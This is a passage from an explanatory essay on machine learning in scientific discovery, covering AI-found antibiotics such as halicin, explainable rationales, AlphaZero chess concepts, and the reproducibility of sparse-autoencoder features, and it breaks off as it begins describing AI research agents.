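The best-known of these molecules is halicin. *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team found it with a neural network trained on a fairly small experiment. They tested 2,335 drugs and natural products on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and 120 of them cut its growth by at least 80%. They then trained the network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would inhibit growth that strongly.

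The team used the network to score the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of 6,111 molecules that others had studied as treatments for human diseases. The team then tested the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were not in the training data, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli* from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules did. The team ran these tests after making the predictions, so the kind of leakage that spoiled the civil war studies could not have inflated the results.

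People then chose halicin from the 51 because it was not yet an approved drug, looked unlike the training molecules, and had low toxicity according to a second network. Halicin, previously a candidate treatment for diabetes, stopped *E. coli* at 2 micrograms per milliliter. In five of six mice with wounds infected by *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that resists many drugs, a halicin cream reduced the bacteria below the detectable level. In another small test, halicin cleared the gut bacterium *C. difficile* from all four infected mice within 96 hours. Three other mice assigned to halicin never developed the infection.

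Later the team retrained the network with its new results and used it to score 107 million molecules from an online database in four days. The team tested 23 that had high scores and little resemblance to known antibiotics. Eight inhibited at least one of five species of bacteria.

### From atoms and bonds to a score

The network was a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as a graph, a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (bonds). The software first describes each atom and bond with a list of numbers encoding properties such as the atom's element and charge, or whether the bond is single or double. It then repeatedly updates each list using the lists for neighboring atoms and bonds, a procedure called message passing.

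A simplified version shows how this works. Take a chain of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, C–C–C–N, and mark nitrogen with 1 and carbon with 0. At each step, every atom adds its neighbors' numbers to its own:

| Step | First C | Second C | Third C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

After three steps, the number for the first carbon depends on the nitrogen three bonds away. Each atom's number now reflects all the atoms within three bonds, which is useful because a drug's effect depends on groups of atoms.

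The halicin network stored a list of 1,600 numbers for each bond, instead of for each atom. At each of five steps, it combined neighboring lists using weights learned in training. It then added up the final lists, appended 200 standard chemical measurements of the whole molecule, and turned the result into a score between 0 and 1. The team averaged the scores of 20 networks, each trained on a different random part of the data.

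These numbers don't show which part of halicin led to its high score, because by the last step the network has repeatedly mixed the contributions of neighboring groups.

### Testing halicin without the network

Stokes and colleagues released their code, their screening data and the scores, so outsiders can train a similar network, but it might not lead them to halicin. Halicin ranked 89th, and the team tested only the top 99. Without the 200 added measurements, halicin rose to 61st. Four other kinds of model ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th.

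These rankings are weak evidence for the conclusion the team drew from them, that its kind of network was important to the discovery, because halicin came from the molecules that this network ranked highest. A fair comparison would also test the molecules that the other models ranked highest and count how many work.

None of this affects the claim that halicin kills bacteria. The team bought its halicin from a chemical supplier, and other laboratories can too. Later studies confirm that it inhibits bacteria but disagree about how easily bacteria become resistant. Stokes and colleagues could not produce resistant *E. coli* in 30 days of exposure. *Halicin*, a study of its potential against animal diseases, found no change in the dose needed to stop *E. coli* or *Staphylococcus aureus* after 40 rounds of growth in a weak concentration of the drug. But *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin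 as an effective drug* found that resistance is possible, as 90 days of exposure raised the dose needed for the same *S. aureus* strain from 8 to 64 micrograms per milliliter. The longer exposure may explain the difference.

The network also gave no indication of how halicin works, since its training data recorded only whether bacteria grew, so Stokes and colleagues had to investigate this in the laboratory. Bacteria power themselves by pumping protons out through their membrane, which creates both a voltage and a difference in acidity. Several experiments suggested that halicin destroys the difference in acidity. For example, it weakened tetracycline, an antibiotic that needs this difference to enter the cell, and strengthened kanamycin, which relies mostly on the voltage.

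Chemists can guess at a reason for halicin's score from its structure. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that halicin, like the older antibiotics nitrofurantoin and metronidazole, has a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) on a five-membered ring. The network may have learned to give higher scores to molecules with that group, but the resemblance alone doesn't show this, or that the drugs work the same way. Stokes and colleagues found that deleting two genes that make *E. coli* sensitive to nitrofurantoin had no effect on its sensitivity to halicin. However, one of 18 mutations in the halicin-resistant *S. aureus* was in a gene linked to metronidazole resistance.

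### From single molecules to a structural class

Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tried to explain a neural network's scores using the network itself. *Nature* published their paper, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, online in December 2023. Collins had also been a senior author on the halicin paper.

They began with a much larger screen, testing 39,312 compounds on *S. aureus*, of which 512 (1.3%) were active. They also measured whether the compounds harmed human liver, muscle and lung cells. They then trained one set of graph networks to predict antibiotic activity and others to predict toxicity, and used them to score 12,076,365 compounds.

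The team kept compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. It removed those with chemical groups that tend to be reactive or to give misleading results in laboratory tests, and those that closely resembled known antibiotics. For the promising compounds, it then looked for a "rationale", a small part of the molecule that gets a high score on its own.

*Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) introduced this kind of search, with a limit of fewer than 20 atoms per rationale. It works as follows:

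1. Start with a whole molecule that the network scores highly.
2. Remove a bond or ring from the edge, so that the rest stays in one piece.
3. Score what is left with the same network.
4. Repeat until the piece is small enough, then go back and try other sequences of deletions.
5. Keep the small pieces that still score highly.

Suppose a molecule scores 0.90. If removing a side chain lowers the score to 0.88, that chain contributed little. If removing a ring instead lowers the score to 0.20, the search will tend to keep the ring.

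There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so the software uses Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's game-playing programs also used. Each branch of the tree is a deletion, and the software follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c · R · √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average score of the final pieces that this deletion has led to so far, and R is the network's score immediately after the deletion. N is the number of times the search has tried this deletion, T is the total number of tries for all the deletions available at that point, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

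Suppose c = 1 and the software has tried one deletion eight times, with Q and R both 0.6, and another once, with both 0.5. T is 9, so the first gets 0.6 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.8 and the second gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 3/2 = 1.25. The software tries the second next, even though its average score is lower, because one try is little evidence of how good it is. As N grows, the second term shrinks and the average score matters more.

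Wong's team grouped compounds that shared a rationale into possible structural classes. A class is more useful to chemists than a single compound because they can keep the shared substructure and vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more potent. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes derived from rationales.

One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and resistant enterococci. It also reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in mice with skin or thigh infections. Cayman Chemical sells one of the compounds as "MRSA antibiotic 1" and reports that 4 micrograms per milliliter stops MRSA and that the compound also works against 40 resistant strains taken from patients. The mice received it as a 1% skin treatment or as an injection of 80 milligrams per kilogram. These figures come from Wong's paper,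 so they are not a replication, but other laboratories can buy the compound and test it themselves.

### What a rationale explains

A rationale shows that one part of a molecule is enough to get a high score from the network. It doesn't show that the part is necessary, since another part might also be enough. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) describes a similar tree search that removes atoms instead of bonds and scores the pieces differently, so it could also select a different part of the same molecule.

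The network's scores for fragments may also be unreliable. Stokes and colleagues warned that their network's accuracy falls as molecules become less like its training data, and the search produces pieces of molecules that may look like nothing in that data. A high score for such a piece still shows how the network responds to it, but may not mean that the piece would kill bacteria on its own.

The rationale doesn't explain how the drug works, even if the network's prediction about the substructure is correct. The search only finds substructures that raise the score. A substructure could raise it because it damages bacteria, or because it was common among active training molecules whose effect came from something else. *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary of Wong's paper in *Nature*, refers to substructures that "underlie selective antibiotic activity",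 which suggests a cause that the search doesn't establish.

The evidence about mechanism again came from laboratory work. In Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the new class disrupts the same power supply in bacterial membranes that halicin does. The article wrongly describes halicin as specific to Gram-negative bacteria, since halicin cleared *C. difficile*, a Gram-positive species, from infected mice.

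*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, also confuses the two kinds of explanation. It praises Wong's method as an advance on "black-box" work such as the discovery of halicin, which it says lacked a mechanistic explanation. As evidence, it cites halicin's Tanimoto similarity of only about 0.21 to known antibiotics. Tanimoto similarity is the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number found in either, so a low value shows that halicin has an unusual structure but doesn't show whether anyone knows how it works. Stokes and colleagues did propose a mechanism for halicin, with experimental support, while Wong's rationales don't supply one.

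If a rationale is right, other molecules containing the substructure should also tend to work. Chemists can test this without the network. They can also test whether the substructure is necessary by making a version of a drug in which only that part is changed.

### The case against explaining models afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known general objection to this kind of explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards can't match the original model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't easily tell which ones. Rudin recommends building models that people can interpret directly, and argues that for many problems these are just as accurate.

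Two molecules can contain the same rationale substructure and still get very different scores, because the network also uses everything that the search removed. A chemist who knows only the rationale can't predict which of the two will score higher.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some explanations hardly depend on what a model has learned. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. To erase what a network had learned, they replaced its trained weights with random numbers, starting from the final layers, and drew the maps again. The maps from some methods changed, but those from some popular methods looked almost the same. These mostly traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would, so a person could easily think they made sense.

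Rationales are less prone to this problem because the search uses the network's score at every step. Scrambling the weights would change the scores, and so probably the rationales. The same paper's other test, which trains a network on shuffled labels and checks whether the explanations change, is harder to dismiss. For antibiotics, this would mean shuffling which compounds were labeled active, retraining, and comparing the rationales. If familiar-looking substructures still appeared, the search would be detecting something other than antibiotic activity.

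The best reply to Rudin is that Wong's team did not ask anyone to trust the rationales. Rudin was concerned with decisions about people, such as parole, where a wrong explanation can hide an injustice. In drug discovery, a wrong rationale mostly wastes some laboratory time, because chemists test the molecules anyway. By the time a drug reaches patients, the evidence for it comes from experiments and trials.

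This reply defends the method convincingly, but it does not show that the rationales describe the network accurately. Compounds that share a substructure also tend to resemble one another in other ways, so a team might find the same class by grouping high-scoring molecules by similarity, without looking for rationales. The higher share of active compounds in the rationale classes shows that these classes are useful for choosing what to test. To find out whether the network relies on the substructure, researchers would need to experiment on the network, for example by swapping the substructure for another and seeing how the score changes.

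Some researchers now work on explanations that match the model more closely. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) concerns counterfactual explanations for graph networks. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar molecule that the model would classify differently. Other researchers study the network's internal activity directly. Neither approach can replace a test on bacteria.

### Molecules that nobody has made before

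Halicin and Wong's compounds came from lists of existing or purchasable molecules. Newer systems design molecules that aren't on any list, which makes the results harder to check because a laboratory may have to make a molecule before it can repeat the work. In 2025 Collins's group at MIT reported two such antibiotics in *Cell*, NG1 for drug-resistant gonorrhea and DN1 for MRSA. B1 TV's *Inteligența Artificială schimbă industria farmaceutică* reports that chemists could make only two of the 80 designs considered for gonorrhea. The other 78 remain untested predictions. NG1 and DN1 both worked in infected mice, but Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026) describes them as candidates that still need testing.

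Stokes, now at McMaster University in Canada, has tried to avoid this problem. His laboratory's SyntheMol-RL designs molecules by combining about 150,000 available chemical pieces through 50 known reactions, according to Technology Networks' *From Algorithms to Antimicrobials*. Each design therefore comes with a plausible way to make it. The system can design up to 46 billion compounds and favors those likely to dissolve in water, which many antibacterial molecules don't do well. In April 2026 the group reported that one of 79 proposed molecules, synthecin, controlled a drug-resistant *S. aureus* wound infection in mice.

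Searching existing molecules also still yields antibiotic candidates. Nahas (2026), in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea*, reports that researchers used AI to choose, from 6 million molecules, a candidate that cured an infection in a small device that imitates human tissue.

Much of this work comes from Collins, Stokes and their collaborators, so success by another group is useful evidence that the general approach works. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* (Köllen, Schuh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a success by a team at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Antwerp, none of whom co-wrote the halicin paper. It does not replicate the claims about NG1, DN1 or synthecin, each of which needs its own test with the same molecule.

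## Reading findings out of a network's internal features

Wong's team learned what its networks responded to by feeding them pieces of molecules and comparing the scores. Other researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If a network outperforms people at a task, its activations may contain knowledge that people lack. Two projects have tried to recover such knowledge, one from a chess program and one from a model of DNA in blood. A second team might not recover the same knowledge, because the same activations can often be divided into features in more than one way.

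Both projects look for features. A layer with 1,000 units turns each input into a list of 1,000 numbers, called activations. A feature is a direction or pattern in those lists that stands for something, such as an exposed king or a short piece of DNA. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in a second list, called a vector, and add up the results.

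### AlphaZero's chess concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human concepts can still be read from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have.

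AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a tree search that explores how the game might continue. The search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Schut's team assumed that the preferred line often contains more of some concept at every step. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the same for the inferior line. Of the vectors that satisfy this, they took the one whose entries have the smallest total size. That tends to set most entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

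Suppose a layer has three units. Over two steps, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and (3, 6, 1), and the inferior line gives (2, 1, 4) and (3, 2, 0). The vector (0, 1, 0) picks out the second unit. It qualifies because it scores higher on the preferred line at both steps, with 5 against 1 and then 6 against 2. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails because at the first step it scores 1 on the preferred line and 4 on the inferior one.

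A good plan may also work by avoiding something, so the team reversed the inequality for those cases. They discarded pairs of lines that AlphaZero valued almost equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added inferior lines that branch off at later moves, because each one rules out more vectors.

This kind of problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Two teams with the same activations and lines should get the same vector, or an equally simple one. They could still get different concepts if they started from different positions or searched different layers.

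Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. To choose which layers to study, they estimated how many independent directions the activations covered in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', although the positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied by the same measure.

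Many of the resulting vectors described known ideas or fitted only one position, so the team applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** The team found positions that illustrate the concept and a younger version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A concept was useful if the student learned more from its examples than from random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
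- **Novelty.** The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

The novelty filter is weaker evidence of novelty than its name suggests. The team derived the vectors from AlphaZero's own games, so some advantage for those games is unsurprising. A concept rare in a sample of grandmaster games may still be familiar to grandmasters, just as chemists may know a compound that is missing from a crystal database.

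### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The team then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each one solved about a dozen puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
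|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With these counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error calculated in the usual way is at least 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

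The cause of the gain is also unclear. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time, and they call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn had not moved, White would have been losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

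Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what this position has in common with the other examples of the same concept. They describe the concept loosely in words, but its exact definition is a vector in AlphaZero's network. They published all the puzzles, so anyone can try them on other players or check the moves with a strong chess program. Outsiders can't repeat the extraction, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. The team also withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. Running the method on Lc0, an open-source program built on the same design, would help show whether these concepts apply to good chess in general or are specific to one network.

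### Sparse autoencoders

Schut's method needs a better and a worse line for comparison, and most scientific models don't provide them. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations in a layer of the model as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A possible reason is that networks store more features than they have units. An autoencoder therefore has many more features than the layer has units.

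If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder first computes a list of feature strengths f, and then uses it to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = max(0, Vx + c)

x̂ = Wf + b

Each column of the table W is the direction of one feature, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts V, c, W and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

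Suppose the activations are (3, 3), the offset is zero, and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). Setting the first two features to 3 and the third to zero rebuilds the activations exactly, with a total strength of 6. Setting the third to about 4.24 and the others to zero also rebuilds them, but with a lower total strength, so the penalty is smaller.

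That preference can be a mistake. The network may have two separate features that happened to be equally strong in every input, and the autoencoder would merge them into one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

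In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported a finding it had made by using a sparse autoencoder to study Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters. The biotechnology company Prima Mente built Pleiades to analyze fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. Its training data covered DNA sequences and the methyl groups attached to them, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when combined with protein markers.

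Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company tried to find out what Pleiades was using. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. Prima Mente had trained a classifier that combined Pleiades's activations for each person's DNA fragments into a single prediction.

Goodfire first trained simple models, called probes, to predict known properties of a fragment from the activations. The probes could recover its methylation and length, but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the classifier may not use it. Goodfire therefore trained a TopK-type autoencoder on the last layer and estimated each feature's influence on the diagnosis using gradients, which measure how much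 the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. But fragment length could plausibly matter too. DNA in a living cell winds around clusters of proteins, which protect it from the enzymes that cut up DNA when the cell dies. A fragment of 147 letters is the length wound around one cluster, and a fragment of 167 includes the stretch that links it to the next. Diseases that change how cells die or pack their DNA might change the mix of lengths. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for cancer, so only the application to Alzheimer's was new.

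When Goodfire plotted the activations, fragments of increasing length formed a U-shaped curve, which bent differently near some biologically meaningful lengths. This is suggestive at best, and the write-up describes a length of 167 as a point of minimum curvature in one place and as a peak in another.

### The simpler classifier

Goodfire then set Pleiades aside and tested its hypothesis with logistic regression. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors for 81 people. With so many candidates, some will match the diagnoses by luck, so Goodfire redrew its training sample at random 100 times and kept the 11 predictors that the selection procedure chose at least 90 times. It left the test patients out of this step, which avoids the leakage that comes from choosing predictors on all the data.

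The test patients were 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. The table gives each classifier's AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Signals used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types that the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

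Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals are so wide that its lead over methylation could be due to chance. The classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire interprets this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that fails on unfamiliar data would score the same.

The larger uncertainty is whether fragment length reflects the disease at all. Goodfire acknowledges that it may instead reflect how the data were collected. For example, if patients' blood samples had sat longer before processing than other people's, Pleiades could have learned to detect the delay. In a separate account of the project for customers, Goodfire lists confounders and limited data among the main difficulties. Goodfire has not established a biological mechanism, and tests on larger groups are under way.

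Any group with DNA sequences from the blood of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people can check this hypothesis by comparing the lengths of the sequences, without using Pleiades or the autoencoder.

### Same data, different features

An autoencoder starts from random values, so training it again with a different seed may produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

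The features come out in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them up before comparing them. They scored each possible pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm then found the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the directions that detect each feature (the rows of V) and once with those that rebuild the activations (the columns of W). A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold is loose, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

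Only 42% of the features were shared across seeds. In a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Adding seeds only slowly reduced the proportion of features found in a single autoencoder. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short joining words. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that another team would find the same feature. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights in 2025 and showed that descriptions can look plausible when there is nothing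 to find.

Autoencoders trained with different seeds can learn different features because their loss, unlike the problem Schut's team solved, is not convex. It has many low points, and the seed helps determine which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement across seeds fell with larger autoencoders and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty also agreed more than TopK versions. They conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

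### How much the disagreement matters

Newer results suggest that the features that disappear are usually the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

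The team deleted features from both groups and measured the damage, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the unstable features still did much less harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Word fragments appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and meanings.

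Together, the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions changed, so they were not just noise. Two surveyors might likewise map the same field with grids at different angles. If this holds for Pleiades, another seed might replace Goodfire's nine features with different ones that still track fragment length. Goodfire's write-up describes only one autoencoder, so the obvious check is to train several more.

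Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) give more reason for concern in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Those trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, and often did about as well on tests such as finding a feature for a given concept. But in one TopK-type autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. In one case, a feature for medical topics, especially cancer, was paired with one for mathematical expressions and computer code.

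| Study | Model | What differed between runs | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Seed | About 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, TopK type | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, older type with a penalty | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 47% |

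The percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and autoencoders differ in size, and Gerasimov's team used an easier test, comparing only the directions that rebuild the activations. Still, an autoencoder that passes the standard tests may share few features with another that passes them equally well. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking reproducibility explicitly whenever researchers treat individual features as scientific objects, as Goodfire did.

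### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a perfectly stable set of features would not settle how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could list possible explanations exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

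There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is "at least one input is on, and not both". Another is "the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse". They always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ, so a claim that the network uses one of them is a claim about what its units compute.

Méloux's team tried two common strategies. One is to look for a part of the network that performs the task on its own and then work out what its units mean. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for units that behave like its intermediate steps. The standard test is to intervene on those units, setting them to the values they would have for another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team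 tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Favoring simpler explanations didn't narrow them down to one either.

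These counts may overstate the practical disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, which wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know the algorithm. Their networks were also tiny, although the last few layers alone of a larger one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 parts that worked. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should have to show it.

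Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. Both claims could be true of the XOR network, since its thousands of explanations all fit well by the standards that Méloux's team tested. Researchers would need a stricter standard of fit to choose one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat the field's success as dependent on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

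### Training autoencoders to agree

One response is to make the features more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Other groups tie each feature to typical examples in the data, or arrange the features in order of importance so that the first few alone give a rough reconstruction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a restriction on the weights and uses Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to measure agreement between seeds.

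Agreement between runs is informative only if they could have produced different results. Two autoencoders with the same seed and data would match perfectly, so their match would not be evidence about the model. One team used a collection of autoencoders released by Google DeepMind and found that features in neighboring layers of Gemma 2 matched well. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably explains part of the match. A method that pushes all autoencoders toward the same answer could also make them share a mistake.

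### Changing a feature to see what happens

Researchers can also remove or strengthen a feature and observe the output. This is better evidence than a description because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested concept vectors by amplifying them inside AlphaZero. Goodfire could delete its nine features and measure how much worse the classifier gets, which would be more direct than estimating their influence from gradients.

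A successful intervention doesn't mean that the explanation is the only one, as the XOR network shows, or that another run would find the same feature. Ghosh and colleagues included several tests that delete features, for example to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Scores on these tests did not improve consistently with more data, even as the share of matching features rose more than tenfold.

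Some conclusions from interventions may be more reproducible than the features themselves. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied autoencoders to networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Yet a measure of how localized the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks with new seeds. This is encouraging, but the two results concern different kinds of repetition, because the first compares autoencoders and the second compares the networks they were applied to.

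### Testing the hypothesis on new data

It is often most useful to test a scientific finding directly rather than ask whether the explanation of the network is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's version of mechanics and get the same predictions. Similarly, whether fragment length distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people doesn't depend on which features led Goodfire to the idea. Goodfire describes its contribution as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first.

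This works because researchers can state the hypothesis about fragment length without mentioning Pleiades. The chess concepts are harder to separate from AlphaZero, which the team needed to choose the puzzles and define the right answers. A player could learn from the examples without learning the concept the vector encodes, and the scores would look the same.

New data must also be good enough to settle the question. Halving the width of Goodfire's confidence interval would take about four times as many test patients, or roughly 100. A larger sample would not remove bias from how clinics collect blood, so the most convincing test would use several clinics that handle samples from patients and healthy people identically.

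## AI research agents and the records they leave

In the chess and Alzheimer's projects, people decided what to test and wrote up the results. AI research agents can now do both, along with the programming and analysis in between. One sentence in an agent's report may depend on hundreds of choices, such as which data to use and which results to leave out. To check that sentence, outsiders often need the trace, the log of what the agent did. Agents can save far more detail than a human team normally would, but most developers have not released it.

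### From an idea to a paper

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and acts on what the model writes. The program sends the model a prompt containing the goal and the work so far. The model might reply with a short script that compares two groups of patients. The program runs the script and adds the output or error message to the next prompt, and the model replies with the next step.

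AI Scientist-v2, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses loops like this to produce entire machine-learning papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe how it works:

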